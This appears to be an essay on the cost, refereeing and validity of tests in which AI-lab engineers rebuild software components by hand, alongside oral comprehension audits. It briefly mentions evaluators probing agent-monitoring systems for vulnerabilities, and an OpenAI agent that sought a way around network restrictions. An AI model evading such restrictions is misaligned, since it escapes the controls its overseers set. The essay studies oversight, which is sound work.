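Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in three months of 2026, according to the prospectus for its share sale. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* divides this among about 5,300 people to get $322,000 each, or around $620 per working hour. That is probably too low, because by the end of June the company had not yet counted its restricted stock as an expense. Counting it would have added $2.9 billion to the company's costs to date, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

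The budgets below assume that staff time costs $1,000 an hour, based on pay at OpenAI. The company's software engineers have base salaries of $170,000 to $490,000, according to federal filings described in Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*. Stock adds an average of about $1.5 million per employee (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*), bringing the total to between $800 and $960 an hour. OpenAI's 110 London staff cost more, at about £2.3 million each in 2025 (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*), or nearly $1,500 an hour.

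Chip prices vary even more. An H100 rented for about $2.35 an hour in spring 2026, after a 40% rise, according to Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for H100s booked and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Google's list price is about $11.06, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). A test needs a block of chips on fixed dates, so Amazon's price of about $6 is a sensible figure to use. Most developers would use their own chips, but chips are scarce, so a test would take them away from other work.

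The value of forgone work, v, is the hardest figure to estimate. Anthropic's revenue over 12 months was $6.6 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is about $3,200 an hour, or $2,200 more than the assumed pay. It is best treated as an upper limit, because customers would keep paying for existing models if a few engineers were away for a month. But when engineers direct agents all day, as OpenAI's researchers do with their 5.7 agent-workdays each, their absence also means losing some of the agents' output. The budgets set v at $500 an hour.

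### Three budgets

In the two-day fault exercise, four engineers try to repair ten planted faults on 64 chips. Other staff spend 96 hours devising the faults, testing them and refereeing, and the organisers need the chips for four days in all.

In the four-week rebuild, three teams of four people work full-time on the same component, and each team has 64 chips. It takes another 600 hours to write the specification and the hidden tests, check the tests against the original, and mark the results.

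In the three-month rebuild, ten engineers build a small but complete pipeline, from raw text to a model that answers questions. The model is about the size of SmolLM3, whose final training run took 220,000 chip-hours. The budget includes another 220,000 chip-hours for trial runs. Preparation and refereeing take 1,500 hours. The security figures in the table are guesses at the cost of isolated machines, a frozen copy of public software and people to control access.

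| Term | Two-day fault exercise | Four-week rebuild by three teams | Three-month rebuild of a small pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team time | $64,000 | $1.92 million | $5.20 million |
| Preparation and refereeing | $96,000 | $0.60 million | $1.50 million |
| Chips | $37,000 | $0.77 million | $2.64 million |
| Security | $10,000 | $0.15 million | $0.50 million |
| Work forgone, beyond pay | $80,000 | $1.26 million | $3.35 million |
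| Total | $287,000 | $4.70 million | $13.19 million |

Preparation is the largest cost of the fault exercise, so running it again with another team would be much cheaper. Team time is the largest cost of both rebuilds, even at Google's list price for chips. If the work the team gives up were worth the full $2,200 an hour beyond pay, it would become the largest item in every budget and nearly double the totals.

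These sums are small for a frontier developer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the small pipeline would cost less than two hours' revenue.

That changes if the pipeline has to run on a frontier-size cluster. At $6 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $600,000 an hour, so 22 hours would double the three-month budget. A week would add about $101 million, and the whole three months would add $1.3 billion. Renting a cluster that large may not be possible, since IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon's H100 clusters go up to 20,000 chips. A developer using its own cluster would have to interrupt training, and the delay could matter more to it than the money. It would do better to rebuild at small scale and use the big cluster for only a few hours, to measure start-up and recovery times.

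### When is the answer worth the price?

A test is worth paying for only if a failure would change what the developer does. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of needing to rebuild its serving stack, and doesn't know whether its staff could. It could spend $10 million a year keeping a human-written version up to date as insurance. If it had no such version and its staff couldn't rebuild the stack, customers would lose the service for an extra two weeks. At Anthropic's recent rate, that is about $2.5 billion in revenue, so the expected loss would be $25 million a year.

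Let q be the probability that the staff would fail. Without a test, the company chooses the cheaper of paying $10 million for the spare version and accepting an expected loss of 25q million. With a perfectly accurate test, it would pay for the spare version only after a failure, at an expected cost of 10q million. The test is therefore worth, in millions of dollars,

min(10, 25q) − 10q.

If q is 40%, the test is worth $6 million, which is more than the four-week rebuild costs. The test is worth $1.5 million if q is 10%, and $2 million if q is 80%. With these invented figures, the rebuild pays for itself only when q is between about 31% and 53%. A company that is fairly sure its staff would fail should skip the test and pay for the spare version. Real tests are less accurate than the one assumed here, which makes them less valuable. However, the engineers would learn something from taking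 part.

A cheaper test would often lead to the same decision. If nobody can find a planted fault in the sampler, the company already knows it needs to train people and improve its documentation. It could run 16 fault exercises for the price of one four-week rebuild. Comprehension audits are cheap too. Seventeen would cost about $1 million if each took 40 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of contributions would fail.

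The four-week rebuild is more useful for deciding whether a recovery plan can rely on people to replace a component in time, because the cheaper tests don't show how many weeks a replacement takes. The three-month rebuild would mostly help a company decide whether it could manage for months without any of its agents, which few companies will need to decide soon.

### Who should referee?

| Referee | Skill | Access | Independence |
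|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reliability staff | Know how the system fails and can write good hidden tests | Already have most of it | Weak, because they work with the people they are testing |
| Internal audit function | Good at checking records, but may lack engineers who can judge a kernel | Broad, if the board supports it | Moderate, because they are outside engineering but have the same employer |
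| Outside evaluators | Can be excellent, but have to learn the company's systems | Whatever the developer allows | Potentially strongest, but the developer usually chooses them |

The people best able to write the specification may also have built the component. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors step aside from any work they contributed to or supervised, and that they rotate between teams. That could be hard at a company that has grown as quickly as Anthropic, where few people can know an older component well without having worked on it. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

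Outsiders can learn enough to be useful within weeks. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a colleague from Redwood Research also took part. But finding a flaw is easier than writing a complete specification, and outside evaluators have few people to spare. The 600 hours of preparation and refereeing for a four-week rebuild would occupy six people for two and a half weeks.

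Dividing the job would make sense. Reliability engineers who didn't build the component could write the specification and the tests, while an outside evaluator picks the component and teams at random, keeps the fidelity criterion and runs the final acceptance tests. The evaluator would then need much less time and technical knowledge, and the company couldn't quietly change the rules after seeing the results.

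### Embedded evaluators and the Illinois audit

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the commitments are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already had a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

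CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, so they could probably referee a rebuild of a job scheduler but not of the model code. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

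An Illinois law enacted in July 2026, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. California and New York have similar laws but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

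Neither the Illinois law nor the companies' commitments are known to require people to rebuild anything. But the law could help enforce a test that a developer had promised to run. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the bill's text before signature, requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a developer put a yearly rebuild in its framework, the auditor would have to check that it took place, which also gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the rebuild out.

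The same text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from linking payment to the results. Its definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's would disqualify an auditor.

### Theft, cramming and competition

Instructions that let a new team rebuild a component would also help a thief. The company's code is already a target, but a clear specification is shorter and much easier to understand. The risk is greatest for a complete pipeline, so a test of rebuilding one should use a public recipe, which would test much the same skills and give a thief nothing new. Organisers can keep the specification for a private component on isolated machines and let outside referees read it only on site. The Illinois text similarly allows developers to stop auditors from copying or removing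 material.

These precautions are worth taking even with a careful evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes restrictions on which devices and programs its staff can use, but METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Teams may also train for the test. Organisers can keep them from studying the component in advance by choosing it on the first morning. They should also write new hidden tests each time, in case people who took an earlier test describe it to colleagues. But the prospect of a test may also improve everyday work. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

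A small test would give rivals who skip it little advantage. A test with twelve engineers would occupy about 0.2% of Anthropic's staff for four weeks. Rivals would gain more if the test took over a frontier cluster, or if the developer had to stop development after failing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will host evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A developer in that position could start with consequences for failure that don't stop its research, such as paying for a spare version or training more people. Stopping work after a failure would be easier to accept if a law applied the same rule to its competitors.

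Finally, a company could keep a failed result secret. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that METR's early work with AI developers was all under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. Under METR's new terms with Anthropic, Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish, so they would be a poor choice to announce the results of a rebuild.

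Employees might also reveal a failed test that the company hid. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process and to send summaries to their directors every quarter. However, the bill's text covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include an engineer who spent four weeks failing to rebuild a kernel. The contract should therefore give the evaluator the right to publish whether each registered test finished and passed, even if the company keeps the technical details secret.

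## Does passing show that people understand the system?

A team can build a working component without knowing how the original works. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the developer's staff understand the system they run, though many people will assume they do if an evaluator publishes a pass.

### Naur's case for rebuilding

The best argument that building something shows understanding comes from computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argues that the main product of programming is a "theory", the knowledge that lets programmers explain a program and answer questions about it as well as write it, and that code and documents are secondary. Someone with this theory can say how the program relates to the work it supports, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it when needs change.

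Naur describes a group of programmers who had to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code and long written discussions of the design, and they could ask the original group for advice. But in several of their main proposals, they ignored features that the documents explained at length and proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that help. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

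In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. A component that agents wrote and nobody studied would never have been alive. A team that rebuilds one has to decide how its parts fit together, so its members probably end up with their own theory of it.

The sociologist Harry Collins reached a similar view of skill in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and scientists couldn't tell whether they had picked up the skill until their own laser worked. People often can't put skills like this into words, so a working rebuild is better evidence of them than an interview, but it doesn't show that the builder could explain what they built.

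In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in your own words and drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. An engineer may have memorised that a checkpointing service copies the weights into ordinary memory so that training can continue during a save. On Hills's account, an engineer who understands this can also work out what would happen if memory were nearly full. A rebuild tests that kind of reasoning whenever the specification leaves a case open, but it doesn't require anyone to explain the system.

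Naur's argument also raises a problem for rebuild tests. He thinks it is "strictly impossible" for a new team to recover a program's theory from documents alone, though his few examples can't support so strong a claim. He would usually prefer the new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, and he expects its theory to differ from the original one. After a rebuild test, though, the company will normally go back to using the original, so the team will have a good understanding of its rebuilt version but not necessarily of the one in use.

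### How a team can pass without understanding

A team might pass by copying a design its members know from a public library. Copying would be fine in an emergency, but would show little about whether they know why the design works.

A team that doesn't understand a fault might also pass by repeatedly changing settings and resubmitting. If each submission has an independent 10% chance of passing, the team has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three submissions and an 88% chance in 20. Organisers should therefore limit the number of submissions and report how many each team used.

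Even a team that has thought hard about the problem may build a system that works differently from the original. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, which compares human minds with AI, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent to the extent that they also go through the same kind of process. Acceptance tests compare outputs, so passing them shows only weak equivalence, and only for the cases tested.

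One of their examples suggests a way to detect copying. Centaur is a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for the purpose. But it often kept matching those choices after researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, so it apparently wasn't using their meaning. Organisers could similarly change one requirement so that the usual public design would fail, for example by requiring a data loader never to put two documents from the same website in one batch. A team working from memory would probably miss this requirement or struggle to meet it. Organisers would have to make the same change to the original system before comparing it with the rebuilt one.

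A team that fails many times doesn't necessarily lack understanding. Richardson and colleagues argue that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, so what matters is whether a failure changes how the team sees the problem. Screen recordings could show this. For example, two teams might both pass after encountering a corrupted checkpoint, one by working out which machine wrote last and testing that idea, and the other by just increasing the waiting time until the error goes away.

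Their account also includes deciding which problems are worth solving. A rebuild hardly tests this, because the organisers choose the component and write the specification.

Team members may themselves mistake passing for understanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents tended to assume that code was correct if it passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. People who have just spent four weeks on a rebuild have even more reason to trust the tests.

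### Finishing a task and learning from it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that people can finish a task without understanding it. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

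All 26 developers with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

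People can fail a test for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure, as an earlier pilot with 20 people showed. Only 60% of those without AI finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of those with it, yet the group without AI did much better on the quiz. Recordings showed several people struggling with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. A rebuilding team could also understand a component well but fail because it lacks a suitable debugging tool or practice with a language. Organisers should record what a team was stuck on when time ran out.

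How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, about the same as people without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, though they finished fastest. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested in learning.

The participants spent at most 35 minutes programming with an unfamiliar library, which is very different from working for weeks on a system in one's own field. But if the result carries over, people who rebuild a component by hand will understand it better afterwards than they did before. A pass would then be better evidence of what the team learned during the test than of what the company's staff knew beforehand. Organisers who want to know what staff already understood should question them before the rebuild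 starts.

Testers also need to consider when people acquired their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and argues that the data companies collect about AI use mostly shows the former. It doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale. Still, Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here, because a pass by engineers who learned to program before AI assistants existed is weak evidence of what their younger colleagues can do.

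Asking staff whether they understand a system isn't enough to show that they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to write detailed explanations of how they worked. They called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings hardly fell for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. Engineers might therefore judge accurately whether they can restart a training run but misjudge whether they know how the recovery software works. People aren't always wrong about their own understanding, though. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI correctly thought it had learned more.

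### Knowing the stack without knowing the model

A team could rebuild the whole training stack and still not know why the trained model behaves as it does. The code sets the network's structure and how training changes its weights, but the model's behaviour depends on the billions of weights that result. Nobody can yet work out most of that behaviour by reading the code or the weights.

Knowing the stack does help explain some strange behaviour. An engineer who understands the sampling code has a good chance of tracing stray Thai characters in an English answer to a serving fault. Someone who knows the data loader might suspect repeated documents if a model recites a text word for word. But being able to rebuild the checkpointing service would not have helped anyone explain why an OpenAI agent looked for a way around network restrictions in September.

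To test this kind of knowledge, a developer could ask staff to predict how a change in the training data will alter a small model's behaviour, then train the model and compare its behaviour with their predictions. Staff might do badly because the science is immature, so the developer should keep these results separate from those of a rebuild. If the two were combined, the developer could present its skill at writing software as evidence that it understands its models.

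### Oral examinations

Comprehension audits test understanding more directly. As Bodkin and colleagues describe them, an auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice, where they must show that they understood the work when they approved it and say if an answer relies on something they learned later.

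They should know the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions behind it thoroughly, but they only need good familiarity with the main results and their analysis. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does beyond what the industry already knows, so passing these audits, like passing a rebuild, doesn't show that they can.

Only one person in the meeting needs to be able to answer each question. This is fair to large teams, but a pass can then depend on a single engineer. An auditor could address this by noting how many people could answer each question.

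The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas or gaps left by a departing colleague. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team fixes the problem. A department that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release software and may have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal, and a failure isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review.

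Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which Claude wrote and they edited. In one, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team's leader explains the design well. The auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the software excludes it. But a colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The software could therefore promote an unfinished run partly because of scores for tests it never took. The team fails, even though its first answers were good and people had reviewed every code change.

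In the other case, an engineer sees a strange swing in a benchmark score, runs the test again with a new random seed on another machine, and reports only the second result. When questioned, the engineer admits that they can't justify leaving out the first result, and passes. The audit is meant to find people who don't know what they did, so it can pass work that rests on poor judgement.

Nobody has piloted these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial at a frontier developer with at least 22 audits, in which two auditors grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. They acknowledge that if the trial found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding gaps. One remedy would be to include people whose level of knowledge isn't in doubt. An auditor could question a component's main author and an engineer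 who has had one day to read the code, without knowing which is which. If both got the same grade, the audit would be of little use.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum a person must understand to oversee an AI system in a particular role. The person must be able to check whether an output is right and not merely plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another.

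This standard is lower than a rebuild test's in one important respect, because Lin and colleagues don't expect people to be able to do all the work by hand. They say a developer needn't memorise syntax, for example. A team could therefore fail a rebuild and still understand the component well enough to oversee it. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest unaided checks such as diagnosing planted bugs and explaining the reasons for new code before writing it.

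They leave each field to work out where the threshold lies. They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low, because AI hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they support it with general arguments about automation and have not measured a collapse. If they are right, a small fall in a developer's yearly test results could come shortly before a serious failure of oversight.

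### What a rebuild and an examination would miss

An oral examination can reveal problems that a rebuild might not, such as the one in the invented promotion software. If the specification said to exclude unfinished runs, a rebuilding team would exclude them and pass. Nobody would learn that the original software promoted them unless someone checked the specification against the code.

A rebuild can expose other problems that an examination would miss. An engineer may be able to explain exactly why a kernel divides a matrix into blocks but take months to write one that runs fast enough. People can also describe a design convincingly while skipping a step they have never done, but a rebuild forces them to do it.

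| Problem | Would a rebuild find it? | Would an oral examination find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write the component by hand | Yes | Probably not, if people can explain it |
| Nobody knows how the original handles an unusual case | Only by luck, if the team builds something different and a test covers that case | Yes, if the auditor asks about it |
| The documents leave out an essential detail | Probably, because the team gets stuck | Perhaps not, if the people present know the detail |
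| Someone has practical skill but explains things badly | No, and the team may pass | The auditor may mistake it for poor understanding |
| Nobody knows why the model behaves as it does | No | No |

These are inferences from how the two tests work, since nobody appears to have given both to the same people. Planted faults would cover part of the gap by testing whether people can apply their knowledge to the original system.

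### From a score to a claim

Specialists in educational testing set out the steps between a score and the claim it is supposed to support, then look for evidence on each step. They call this a validity argument. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar format for audit reports, one that cites the evidence for each claim about people's understanding.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its staff understand the checkpointing service because one team has rebuilt it.

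| Step in the argument | How it could fail | How organisers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The rebuild passed, so it works | The tests missed a fault | Run the same tests on copies with known faults |
| It works, so the team worked out how to build it | The team copied a public design or passed by luck | Change a requirement, limit submissions and check the recordings |
| The team worked out how to build it, so its members understand it | They can't explain it or change it safely | Ask for explanations and set a new requirement |
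| They understand their version, so they understand the original | The original works differently | Ask for predictions about the original and run it |
| They understand the original, so the rest of the staff do too | The team isn't typical | Test several randomly chosen teams |

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 59% chance of holding (0.9⁵). The claim could still be true if the argument fails, but the test would not have shown it. The fourth step is probably the weakest, for the reason Naur gives. A developer that claims only that work could continue needs a working rebuild and a team it could call on in an emergency, but not most of these steps.

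Organisers can also estimate how much a pass should change their minds. Let U mean that a team understands the component. Then

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) P(U) / [P(pass | U) P(U) + P(pass | not U) P(not U)].

Suppose half of all teams understand the component, 80% of those would pass the rebuild, and 40% of the others would pass anyway by copying or luck. A pass then raises the probability that a team understands the component from 50% to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 25%. If the organisers add tasks that 80% of teams with understanding would pass but only 10% of the others would, a team that passes both the rebuild and the tasks has a 94% chance of understanding the component. This assumes that, among teams with the same level of understanding, passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely. A generally strong team might do well on both, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

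### Three tasks to add

In the first task, people predict how the original system behaves, such as what a data loader does when a run loses machines. Suppose the checkpointing service saves every five minutes and takes four minutes to write each checkpoint. Organisers ask what will happen if the storage runs at half speed. Each write will take eight minutes, so the next save will be due before the last one has finished. The service might skip the new save, make training wait, or keep both copies in memory until a machine runs out. An engineer can work out these possibilities from general knowledge but has to know the code to say which is right.

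Someone who guesses on ten questions, each with three plausible answers, has a 2% chance of getting seven or more right. Organisers should ask one set of questions before the rebuild, without giving away the design, and another afterwards, once the team has had a day to read the original code. A second group could spend the same number of weeks reading that code without rebuilding anything. If the second group did as well on the later questions, the company could teach people the system more cheaply by giving them time to read.

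Organisers should also have each team member explain a design choice alone, so that one strong engineer can't answer on everyone's behalf. They might ask why the service copies checkpoints into memory first. Most engineers will know, so it matters more whether they can say when copying would be a bad idea. A 384-gigabyte checkpoint takes up little memory per chip on a cluster of 1,024 chips. If only eight chips share it, each needs 48 gigabytes, and the server may not have enough memory. Someone who has only memorised the reason for copying is unlikely to think of this.

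For the last task, the team adapts the component to a new requirement, such as letting the evaluation team load a model's weights without the optimiser's running averages. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work, but some fit the design and others are patches that make later changes harder. Both kinds can pass an automatic test, so two engineers who know the design should judge each change separately, without knowing who made it. To test understanding of the system in use, the team should adapt the original as well as its own version.

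One of the new requirements should be impossible to meet. For example, organisers could require the service to write the full 384 gigabytes in ten seconds to storage that accepts only 10 gigabytes per second. The write would take at least 38 seconds, and a team that understands the service should say so before writing any code. This tests whether people know when to stop. Lin and colleagues consider that ability essential to oversight, and an ordinary rebuild never tests it. Together, these tasks might take four people two days, or 64 person-hours, on top of the 640 person-hours for a four-week rebuild.
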